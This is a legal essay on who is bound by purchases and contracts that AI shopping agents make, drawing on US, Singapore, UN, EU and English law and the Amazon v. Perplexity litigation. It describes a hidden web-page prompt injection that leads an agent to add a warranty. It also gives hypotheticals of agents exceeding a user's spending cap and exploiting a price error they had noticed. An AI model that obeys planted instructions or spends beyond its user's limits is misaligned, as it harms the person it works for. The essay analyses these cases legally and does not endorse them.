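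If the AI provider is a principal, it is generally a party to the contract, so the seller of a printer could demand payment from it. But the provider doesn't want the printer and never agreed to buy it, and a court would be reluctant to make it the buyer. If the provider is instead the user's legal agent, the Restatement already forbids it to take a secret benefit from the seller, and the user can sue it directly. *Agents Aren't Agents* similarly concludes, by elimination, that the provider is the legal agent and is fully responsible for what its software does. The software can't be the user's agent, and it can't be the provider's subagent either, because a subagent must itself be able to answer to the principal.

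Not every use of AI creates this relationship. In the same paper's example, asking a chatbot to find cheap flights involves no agency because it affects no third party. Someone who books through an airline's own AI agent is the third party, since that software works for the airline. When a provider does qualify as a user's agent, its terms of service may limit what the user can recover.

### A legal status for software

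Powell would go further and let autonomous systems be persons for the purposes of agency law. The argument depends on distinguishing automated systems, which perform complex tasks in settings their designers planned for, from autonomous ones, which can respond to events their designers didn't foresee. Powell thinks the Restatement's drafters had only automated systems in mind, and that the law should recognize autonomy where it exists.

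Failing that, Powell suggests an indirect route that the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed. Someone sets up a limited liability company, puts the software in control and arranges for the company to have no human members. The company is a legal person, so it could hold money and serve as an agent. Whether this works depends on each state's statute, and a legislature that disliked the result could amend the law.

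A limited legal status for AI agents could have practical benefits. If the law required each agent to have its own insured fund, an injured person would know whom to claim against and wouldn't need to prove which of several companies caused the error. *Law-Following AI* (2025) describes AI agents as "a new type of actor" and discusses how to design them to obey human laws. A statute could give such an actor duties and a fund to pay from without giving it rights, such as the right to vote or own a house.

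The fund is also the main danger, because a company might use it to limit its liability. Roman masters could let a slave trade with a set sum, and creditors could often recover no more than the fund's value. A company that gave its AI agent $10,000 and a separate legal identity might likewise hope to lose no more than that. Desai and Riedl warn that personhood for software could create this kind of liability shield.

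Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient (excerpted in Marginal Revolution, *Governing agentic AI*, 2026). Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but they act through human officeholders whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace. A company run by software might have no such person. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), think that courts can get the practical benefits of personhood by attributing an AI system's conduct to people and companies. The law firm Jones Walker explains that they separate an entity's status from attribution, which "can operate without status". Attribution seems the better course for now, because a new legal person would help an injured customer only if it had money, and legislators can require companies to carry insurance without creating a new legal person.

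### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that a traveler could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but its answer linked to a page that said the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for the two flights and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

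Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", though the airline hadn't used those words. He called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything there, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. He also found that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

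The decision is much narrower than commentators often suggest when they cite it as settling who is responsible for AI. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided a claim of negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that harmed someone who relied on it. Air Canada never disclosed how the chatbot worked and failed to produce the contract terms it relied on. The chatbot gave information but did not buy anything. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other private-law scholars, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

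The airline's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies are regularly held responsible for what their human representatives tell customers. Cases are harder when the software acts for the customer, because the customer and the software's provider can each plausibly claim that the other was in charge of it.

### The $900 printer

The physician told her AI agent to spend at most $200 on an office printer. Suppose it orders one for $900 with her card, the seller ships it, and she wants to know who must pay the extra $700.

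On the tool view, the order counts as her own, just as if she had typed the wrong model number. The cap was a setting on her own equipment and the seller never saw it, so she owes $900. Statutes on electronic contracts may lead to the same result. She can use the shop's return policy like any other customer. Otherwise, her complaint is against whoever supplied the faulty tool.

To apply the test for actual authority, suppose she had sent a human assistant with a $200 limit. He couldn't reasonably have believed that she wanted to spend $900, so he had no actual authority to do so. If actual authority were the only way to bind her, the seller would have no contract with her and would have to pursue the assistant for claiming authority he lacked. If she had to pay anyway, she could recover the $700 difference from him. Riedl and Desai work through a similar case in which an agent with a $100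 limit spends $150 and owes the extra $50.

A court can't complete this calculation for an AI agent, because the agent has no beliefs to assess and no $700 to pay. The court could instead ask what a reasonable assistant would have believed and reach the same answer about authority, but it could order only a person to pay. If the provider is the physician's legal agent, she has a claim against it to the extent its terms allow.

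Apparent authority depends on what the seller reasonably believed because of something the physician did. Suppose the AI agent identifies itself as acting for her and uses the shop account she connected to it. Doctors' offices buy $900 printers all the time, so the seller could reasonably think she had approved the order. She therefore owes the seller $900 despite her private cap, just as the £500 limit did not affect sellers who dealt with the managing director in Lord Denning's example. But if the seller relied only on a message from the software stating a $1,000 budget, the message would not create apparent authority, because that has to come from the principal.

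In many online orders, however, the seller sees the physician's name and card and assumes that she placed the order herself. Because the seller doesn't believe it is dealing with an agent, apparent authority doesn't strictly apply. Another rule in the Restatement might. Someone who carelessly leads a seller to believe that a transaction is on her account can be liable if the seller relies on that belief to its detriment. Shipping the printer might well be enough reliance, but the physician could argue that giving her card to ordinary shopping software wasn't careless. If the provider had bought the printer in its own name without revealing that it was acting for her, a further rule would prevent her from relying on her secret cap. Under the tool view, the seller gets paid without needing any of these rules, which is much of that view's appeal.

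The physician will therefore usually have to pay the seller, and the theories differ mainly on whether she can recover the $700 from someone else. She could improve her position by making the cap visible to the seller. Desai and Riedl point out that software can require the other side to know the limits of an agent's authority, whereas the law depends on human agents to mention them. If her order had carried a $200 limit that the seller's system could read, the seller couldn't reasonably have believed that she approved $900. Even on the tool view, her order would have contradicted itself. But if she learns the price and keeps using the printer, a court may well find that she ratified the purchase.

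### Instructions with gaps

The $900 printer is an easy case because the physician named a figure. People usually give less specific instructions. In an example from Desai and Riedl, someone tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably has authority to do so, because actual authority includes implied authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands to be part of the job, and speed clearly matters more here than saving $75.

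Computer scientists have a similar problem, because nobody can write down every constraint on a real-world task. Developers therefore train AI systems to fill the gaps in ways that people would accept, but the results can be odd. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43, with taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. A human assistant sent out for eggs during a bird flu outbreak might also have wondered whether to pay a high price or come home without any.

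A court can decide what the human assistant was authorized to do by asking what a reasonable person in his position would have understood. Such a person would probably have called before buying the eggs. For software, it is unclear whose position the court should use. The phrase "reasonable AI agent" has no settled meaning yet, for the reasons Cheong and colleagues give. The court could instead ask what a reasonable user would expect from the product, but the answer might then depend on the provider's advertising. The same request can also produce different purchases on different days, and the provider's instructions, which the user has never read, may be part of the reason.

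Even the $200 cap was ambiguous, because the physician didn't say whether it included tax, delivery or the first set of ink cartridges, which could easily bring the cost of a $190 printer to $230. A human assistant who was unsure could ask. Developers can make an AI agent ask too, but an agent that asks about everything would save her little effort. A payment card with a $200 limit would have blocked the $900 order but not the purchase of a $199 printer that can't scan, and a court would still have to decide whether she had authorized that purchase.

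## Contracts made by software

Businesses let computers place orders long before AI agents existed. In the 1990s, a carmaker's system could detect that parts were running low and send an order to the supplier's system, which confirmed it and arranged the shipment without any employee looking at it. Contract law requires two parties to agree, and no human had agreed to that particular order, so a court might have refused to enforce it. US lawmakers removed that doubt with two statutes, which now apply to most purchases by AI agents.

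The state statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal statute, E-SIGN, dates from 2000 and appears in the U.S. Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*.

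### The state rules

UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated system that starts an action, or responds to an electronic message, "without review or action by an individual". An AI agent that chooses a printer and pays for it fits this definition. One that fills the cart and waits for its user to press the button probably doesn't, because the user reviews the order and places it herself. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, adds that the review or action must be absent "at the time of the action or response", so an agent still qualifies if its user looks through the receipts every evening.

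The official comments to UETA call an electronic agent a tool and generally hold whoever employs a tool responsible for the results. Despite its name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. The drafters foresaw that this approach might become too simple. They quoted a 1996 article about computers that might "learn through experience" and rewrite their own instructions. They left courts free to interpret the definition to account for such abilities, but didn't say what should follow if a court did so.

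Section 14 addresses the carmaker's problem by providing that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction* enacts this rule in the same words. According to the drafters, the necessary human intention comes from programming and using the machine. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent, for example by ordering a book from a website. In both cases, ordinary contract law determines the terms.

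Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". A party can prove this in any way, for example by showing that an order came through a password-protected account. The comments give three examples of a purchase order attributable to the buyer: she types her name on it, her employee does so with her authority, or her computer issues it when the stock figures it receives are within limits she programmed. The drafters gave no example of a computer that buys something its owner had ruled out.

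The introduction to UETA supports two different answers in that case. One passage states that the actions of machines will bind the people who use them, whether or not anyone reviews the transaction. Another leaves attribution to law outside the Act. The second passage fits the Act's text better, because section 9 never defines when something is a person's act. The comments also refer to "the person operating or programing the machine" as if this were always one person. The carmaker probably came close to doing both, but a physician who uses an AI agent only operates it, while its provider trained it and wrote many of its instructions.

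### "Legally attributable"

Under E-SIGN, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define this phrase. E-SIGN also preserves all other rules about people's rights and obligations, except requirements that a record be written, signed or on paper. A court therefore has to turn to state law, where section 9 of UETA refers it to the law outside UETA. This returns the court to the dispute over whether an AI agent is simply its user's tool or whether agency law should apply by analogy.

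Attribution is easy when the agent buys what its user asked for, but much harder when someone else has interfered. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions for shopping agents to add a $60 warranty, and the physician's agent follows them. The order comes from her account, with her password, and the comments to section 9 treat such security evidence as a way to answer a claim that a hacker intervened. But here the evidence proves only that the session was hers, not whose instructions the agent was following. If the seller planted the text, a court could refuse to enforce the warranty because of fraud. If an outsider planted it without the seller's knowledge, neither statute settles whether the physician or the seller should bear the loss.

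### Who can undo a mistake

Section 10 of UETA lets people cancel some mistaken orders, and parties can't contract out of that right. Its text doesn't support using it to undo mistakes made by a user's own AI agent, though some commentators have read it that way. Their reading would help the physician whose agent bought the $900 printer.

The relevant paragraph protects an individual who makes an error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. A typical case is a shopper who enters 10 instead of 1 on a website that has no confirmation page. She can cancel if she promptly tells the seller, takes reasonable steps to return the goods, and has not used them or benefited from them. The drafters wanted to give sellers a reason to add confirmation pages.

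When the physician's own agent picks the wrong printer, she did not make the error herself, and she was not dealing with another person's electronic agent. A comment by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws limits the paragraph to human error. A mistake by an electronic agent is a "system error", and other rules apply to it.

The best argument for the broader reading is that the agent is a tool, so its acts, including its errors, are the user's own. On this view, she made the errors in dealing with the seller's website, which is itself an electronic agent. But the paragraph consistently distinguishes individuals from electronic agents, and the comment leaves out the agent's own errors. Comments aren't binding, though courts usually give them weight. The argument would also fail at any shop with a confirmation page, because an agent that clicks past the page has had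 its opportunity to correct the order.

Another argument is that the AI agent counts as its provider's, so a user who gives it a badly worded instruction has made an error in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". This reading fits the words better but helps her little, because the paragraph releases her only from the record that the provider received. She might escape a $30 subscription that she accidentally bought from the provider, but she still owes the seller for the printer because he received a separate order.

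| What goes wrong | Does the rule on individual error help? |
|---|---|
| A buyer enters 10 instead of 1 on a seller's site with no confirmation page | Yes, if she acts promptly and has not used the goods |
| She makes the same slip in a chat with the seller's AI agent, which never asks her to confirm | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Her own AI agent orders 10 instead of 1 | No |
| She tells her own AI agent to buy 10, meaning 1, and it obeys | No, at least not against the seller |
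| The seller's AI agent quotes the wrong price | No |

Another paragraph of section 10 could do more for people who use AI agents. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an erroneous record that the procedure would have caught. According to the comments, this covers machine errors as well as human ones, and the procedure can be as simple as a phone call. A clinic could agree with its supplier that the supplier will text the office manager before accepting any order over $200. If the clinic's AI agent then orders a $900 printer by mistake and the supplier ships it without texting, the clinic has a decent case for canceling. The supplier could reply that section 10 concerns errors in transmission, and that the order arrived exactly as the agent sent it.

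Otherwise the general law of mistake applies. The drafters based section 10 on the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, under which a party who alone was mistaken can avoid the contract only if she did not bear the risk of the mistake. In addition, the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. A seller has no reason to think that an order for one $900 printer is a mistake, but may have reason to think so if a practice with two doctors orders 90 of them.

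### What the statutes leave out, and New York

UETA covers only transactions, defined as dealings between two or more people in business, consumer or government matters. The parties must have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer this from what they did. The Act excludes wills, the trusts they create, and most of the Uniform Commercial Code, including the parts on checks, bank transfers and investment securities. It does apply to sales and leases of goods, so it covers the physician's printer contract, but other law mostly governs her shares.

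The U.S. Code has similar exclusions for E-SIGN and adds adoption, divorce and other family matters, court papers, and documents that must travel with hazardous materials. It also excludes certain critical notices, such as those of a utility shutoff, an eviction or foreclosure, the end of health or life insurance, or the recall of a dangerous product. Where an exclusion applies, these statutes don't remove the obstacles that other law creates, but the exclusion itself doesn't prevent anyone from using software. Brokers, for example, have traded shares electronically for decades under separate rules.

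New York's Electronic Signatures and Records Act gives electronic signatures and records the same force as paper ones, but it has no counterpart to UETA's rules on contracts between programs or on mistakes made with them. E-SIGN partly fills this gap, because the U.S. Code lets a state without UETA depart from the federal rule only through procedures that are consistent with it and favor no particular technology. A New York court therefore can't reject an interstate sale just because an AI agent made it, but it must find the rules on attribution and mistake in ordinary case law. The main practical loss for shoppers is the statutory right to cancel a mistyped order.

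### *B2C2 v. Quoine*

The leading decision on mistakes in contracts between programs is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), from the Singapore Court of Appeal. Five judges considered 13 cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market price.

Quoine ran an exchange and also traded on it, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. By its own estimate, it placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, which give other traders someone to buy from and sell to. B2C2 traded there with a program that calculated its prices from the orders already on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote the program, realized it would stall if there were too few orders to work from, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price in April 2017 was around 0.04 bitcoin.

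On April 13 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its trading program, which stopped placing orders. By April 19 few orders were left. The exchange's software calculated from those orders that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described filled orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

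Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the two customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. The majority disagreed. In their view, the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down, but they had not been mistaken about any term of the contracts, since the programs on both sides had arrived at the price as designed.

The majority also found that B2C2 lacked the necessary knowledge. B2C2's program was deterministic (it always gave the same output for the same input), so the court looked to the state of mind of its programmer, Boonen. It asked whether he had set the fallback price with actual or constructive knowledge that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. Anything that he or whoever was running the program learned before the trades would also have counted. But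 Boonen had thought such trades unlikely and chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and protect the company. B2C2 won on the contract claim.

Jonathan Mance, the one dissenting judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and he thought it wrong to ignore the facts at the time of the trades merely because no human was watching. He would have asked what a trader who knew those facts would have concluded. Boonen himself reacted the morning after the trades by emailing Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

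The majority's approach gives traders certainty, which matters a lot on an exchange where one trade quickly leads to others. The traders had also chosen a system in which nobody checks individual trades. Mance's approach is fairer to whoever suffers a freak loss, but it would reopen trades once one party can see how badly it did.

### Models that nobody programmed to choose a price

The majority limited its rule to deterministic programs. The trial judge had already said that the law would need to develop for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

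Boonen could explain in court why he had chosen 10 bitcoin, but nobody chooses an AI agent's price in this way. Engineers train the model months before it makes an offer, without knowing what its users will buy, and the user may have typed only a sentence. If a court asks what the programmer knew about a particular mistake, it will nearly always find that the programmer knew nothing. People who use AI agents could then keep the profit from an error when a human trader would have to give it back.

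The difficulty is that nobody selects an AI model's output or has a reason for it. Making the model predictable doesn't solve this, though a provider can sometimes configure it to give the same output for the same input. The Singapore rule also counts what the person running the program learns before the contract forms, and that part still applies to AI agents. A user who sees that her agent is buying mispriced goods and lets it continue has the relevant knowledge.

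But the agent's records may reveal a mistake that no human noticed. Suppose a shop accidentally lists a $900 printer at $9. A buyer's AI agent writes in its log that the price is probably a typing error, then orders 50. A human buyer who had thought this couldn't hold the shop to the deal, but the programmer rule would count nobody as knowing about the mistake. Mance's test would let the shop cancel, because any human who saw the order would recognize the mistake. The shop could also cancel under Ayres and Balkin's principle that replacing a human agent with software should not lower anyone's legal duties. Either seems better than the programmer rule here, because the log shows that the buyer's side had the information, even if it doesn't show why the agent placed the order.

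### The United Nations model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes for countries to enact. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators the following year (UNCITRAL 2025). The Model Law expressly covers systems that work in a "non-deterministic manner".

The model law is clearer on attribution than the US statutes. The parties to a contract can agree on their own procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. The physician used her agent to buy a printer, so the $900 order would be hers. The hidden $60 warranty is less certain, since she could argue that she never used the agent for the purpose of buying warranties.

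An optional article protects people from some unexpected actions. The other side can't rely on a system's action if the person using the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that she didn't. This would not help with the $900 printer, because the seller had no way to know about her $200 limit. Quoine's customers would have had a better argument, because hardly anyone expects to pay 250 times the market price. But the article doesn't specify when to judge the other side's knowledge, and Boonen learned of the trades only the next morning.

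The model law has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, expected this to take time because lawmakers have other priorities. Their text offers terms that businesses can put into their own contracts in the meantime. It is a working draft for a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute, a private body that proposes law reforms, and the Institute has not adopted it.

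The draft contains three possible definitions of an "unexpected outcome". One depends on the limits that the user set, so it covers the $900 printer even though the seller never saw the $200 cap. Another depends on limits in the contract, so it covers the printer only if the parties wrote the cap there. The third depends on what the parties could reasonably expect, and an ordinary $900 printer would probably not count as unexpected. Sellers will presumably resist the definition based on the user's limits, because it would make them bear the risk of instructions that they can't see.

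### England and the European Union

English courts already enforce contracts that software makes. In a 2007 case that the Singapore Court of Appeal relied on, software issued insurance policies automatically within limits that the insurers had set. The English court held the insurers to those policies even though they might not yet have known about them. In July 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published a discussion paper on AI and the law, but it didn't propose new rules for contracts, so an English court would apply existing law. Quoine's customers may fare worse under that law than under Singapore's, because English case law, on balance, doesn't recognize the kind of relief that Mance wanted to give.

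The European Union has no general rule on who is bound by an AI agent's order and leaves the question to national contract law. EU consumers often don't need such a rule, because they can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, whether the mistake was theirs or their agent's. Since June 2026, online sellers have had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites. UK consumers have the same 14 days, but US law gives no general right to return online purchases. The withdrawal right has exceptions, such as made-to-order goods and hotel bookings for fixed dates, and it doesn't cover professional purchases, such as those a physician makes for her practice.

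In 2025, the European Law Institute also adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumers. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner note that these rules are much broader than the UN model law, because they cover both the contract under which a consumer gets the assistant and the contracts it makes for her.

### A coffee contract that nobody read

A café owner in a state that has adopted UETA tells her AI agent to "find" a supplier of 20 kilos of coffee a month for at most $20 a kilo. Her agent negotiates with a roaster's AI agent, and within a minute they settle on $18 a kilo. The final document also commits her to twelve months, charges her half the price of any remaining months if she leaves early, and sends disputes to arbitration. Each agent adds its principal's name at the end, and neither the café owner nor the roaster opens the file.

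There is probably a contract. Section 14 of UETA allows two electronic agents to form one without human review, and both businesses showed their willingness to deal electronically when they sent software to negotiate. The year's coffee costs $4,320, and a sale of goods for $500 or more generally requires a signed record. UETA accepts an electronic signature if a person adopted it with the intent to sign. The National Consumer Law Center's *Challenging Electronic Assent* explains that whoever wants to enforce the contract must prove that it was properly formed. The roaster would need to show that the café owner had set up her agent to conclude deals, not just look for offers, and "find" could mean either. If she accepts a delivery knowing where it came from, she will at least have to pay for that coffee.

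If there is a contract, its terms are normally those in the document, because people who sign without reading are usually bound. If the agents exchanged two different forms, there can still be a contract under the Uniform Commercial Code, but terms that appear in only one form may not become part of it, especially if they would materially change the deal. If the roaster's agent only linked to terms on a website, courts ask whether a reasonable person would have noticed the link. This test fits software poorly, because software can read white text on a white background as easily as a headline. A court could find that the café had notice because its agent processed every word. It would be safer to require terms that a human could have found, since otherwise sellers could write terms that only machines would see.

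The café owner has few ways out of the twelve-month contract. The rule on individual error doesn't apply, because she made no error in dealing with the roaster's agent. The ordinary doctrine of mistake would also be difficult to use, since she had no mistaken belief about the contract's length. She didn't check it, and the law usually puts that risk on the person who chose not to read. UETA still lets courts refuse enforcement for fraud, duress or unconscionability. Her best option is probably to challenge the early-exit charge, which a court might strike down as a penalty if it far exceeds the roaster's likely loss.

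By contrast, under a Zambian statute, *Electronic Communications and Transactions* (2009), a party dealing with an electronic agent was not bound by terms unless a natural person representing that party could have reviewed them before the agreement. If the two agents finished in a minute without pausing for approval, the café owner could argue that no such review was possible. The roaster could argue the same, since it was also dealing with an electronic agent. A rule like this protects people from terms they had no chance to review but would make fast automated deals unreliable for both sides.

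The roaster might also want to get out of the contract. Suppose the agents agreed on $1.80 a kilo instead of $18 because of a misplaced decimal point in the roaster's price file. Unlike Quoine's customers, the roaster would be mistaken about a term. A US court would ask whether the café had reason to know of the mistake, and a price at a tenth of the usual level is strong evidence that it did, particularly if its agent had compared other offers. Under the Singapore rule, the court would have to consider what the engineers behind the café's agent knew, though they have never heard of either business.

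If the café's agent simply talked the roaster's agent down to $1.80, it is less clear that there was any mistake. A human salesman who bargains badly can still bind his employer. In B2C2's case, the judges could compare the trades with what Boonen had written his program to do, but a trained model has no comparable specification for each deal. The roaster's best evidence would be its own instructions to its agent. If they set a minimum price of $15, the roaster could show that something had gone wrong, but it would still have to prove that the café had reason to know of the mistake.

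## Accounts, passwords and payments: whose permission counts

A shopper might let an AI agent use her Amazon account even though Amazon forbids it. In September 2026, people who sent Meta's Muse agent to shop there began seeing a popup message that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

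Both the shopper and Amazon have a plausible claim to decide whether her AI agent may use her account. The account holds her card, address and order history, and the purchase is hers to make. But the servers belong to Amazon, and her account only gives her permission to use them on Amazon's terms. She can't give an outsider a right to use them that Amazon never gave her. The hard question is whether her agent counts as an outsider or as a tool she is using to access the account herself.

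### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains how the Assistant works. When a user asks it to find a printer on Amazon, it takes a screenshot of the page in her browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers determine the next step and send back an instruction, such as clicking on a search result. Her browser carries out the instruction and sends the resulting request to Amazon. Every request therefore reaches Amazon from the user's own computer, in a session where she has logged in.

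Amazon tried to stop this before it sued. According to its complaint, summarized in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Perplexity also declined to use a user-agent string, a line of text that software sends to a website to identify itself, which would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. In October, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon, accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop.

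Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and under a similar California statute. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. A business that loses at least $5,000 as a result can also sue.

The leading precedent seemed to favor Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users willingly shared their passwords with it. Power Ventures ran a site that combined people's social media accounts, and it kept using Facebook members' accounts after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The judges compared the company to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and then arrives at the bank with a shotgun.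 The bank can turn him away even though the friend agreed to let him open the box. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had yet applied this rule to AI agents.

Perplexity had also continued after receiving a letter. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. She found that Perplexity had probably broken the law by entering users' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. Her order banned the agent from Amazon.com and required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there. The ban never took effect. The Ninth Circuit suspended it about a week later, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on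 Amazon for Now* (2026), and set it aside on August 4.

### "A tool, not a person"

The Ninth Circuit decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so whether Perplexity had authorization didn't matter. The court therefore did not decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed its customers' consent.

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The court first considered Perplexity's own servers, which exchanged data with the Assistant but never directly with Amazon. Only a browser contacts a website's server to fetch a page, and this browser ran on the user's computer.

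The court then considered whether Perplexity used the Assistant as a tool to access Amazon. It concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not access it merely by receiving the user's screenshots and sending back instructions.

The Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon either, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read that word to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool ...". This left the user as the only person who had accessed Amazon.

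The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The same words of the CFAA govern prosecutions and civil suits, so a broad reading in Amazon's case would also apply to prosecutions, and the court worried that users might become criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. The California statute is broader because it also covers causing access, but the court thought it too concerned the person responsible, and reached the same result.

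*Power Ventures* remains good law. According to Ropes & Gray, the court explained that the earlier decision focused on authorization and assumed, without much analysis, that Power Ventures itself accessed Facebook. The two decisions are therefore consistent, but much depends on what counts as "access". Stockopedia reported that Judge Eric Tung had suggested at the hearing that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters. On that description, the case looks much like *Power Ventures*.

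The court's reasoning is weakest on control. Perplexity's servers choose nearly every click, while the user may type only one sentence. In a petition for a new hearing before 11 judges, Amazon gave the example of a user who types "order paper towels", after which Perplexity's system picks Amazon, uses her stored login and completes a purchase, although she never chose to visit Amazon. This is a good objection to the idea that she directs each step. But her browser still makes the requests, and someone who asks software to buy paper towels anywhere has arguably accepted whichever store it picks. The Ninth Circuit rejected the petition on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

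### Agents that run somewhere else

The court wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and its reasoning depends heavily on how Comet works. Muse, by contrast, has its own browser on a dedicated cloud computer, where it also stores users' login details, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). When Muse opens a page on Amazon, the request comes from a machine that Meta runs. A court that followed the first step of the *Perplexity* reasoning could easily find that Meta had accessed Amazon's servers, and *Power Ventures* would then be a serious problem for Meta.

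Meta could reply that each of these computers serves one person, who is in effect renting it. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy, points to a copyright case that offers some support. In *Cablevision*, a cable company stored television recordings on its own equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. By the same logic, the user who asks Muse to order a printer is the one accessing Amazon, through a remote computer. But Muse may choose both the store and the printer, while Cablevision's customers chose the programs themselves.

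Where the browser runs is a poor test of who is in charge, because a shopper can give Comet and Muse the same instruction and either can make all the same choices for her. The test's practical advantage is that engineers can apply it before they launch a product.

Meta's design keeps passwords in secure storage, so Muse can use them without seeing them. This should make it harder for a malicious web page to trick the agent into revealing a password. The design doesn't fully answer Amazon's complaint that Muse captures and stores customers' credentials, because the credentials are still stored on a computer that Amazon doesn't control.

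The evidence about Comet may change too. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The August ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction and was based on the evidence available then. If Amazon proves that Perplexity's servers do more than the judges believed, the trial court could reach a different result.

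### What this means for the user

The ruling helps Perplexity by treating the user as the one who acts. But unlike Perplexity, the user has an Amazon account and has accepted its Conditions of Use. The court noted in a footnote that its decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through those terms, so she may be breaking a contract each time she sends a forbidden agent to the store.

Amazon has little reason to sue the customer over one printer order, since it causes almost no provable loss. It could close her account instead, and she might lose access to e-books and other things tied to it. She is also unlikely to have violated the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to see information on a computer does not violate the CFAA by using that access for an improper purpose.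 A customer is entitled to see her own orders. Her legal risk would be much greater if Amazon closed the account and she found another way in.

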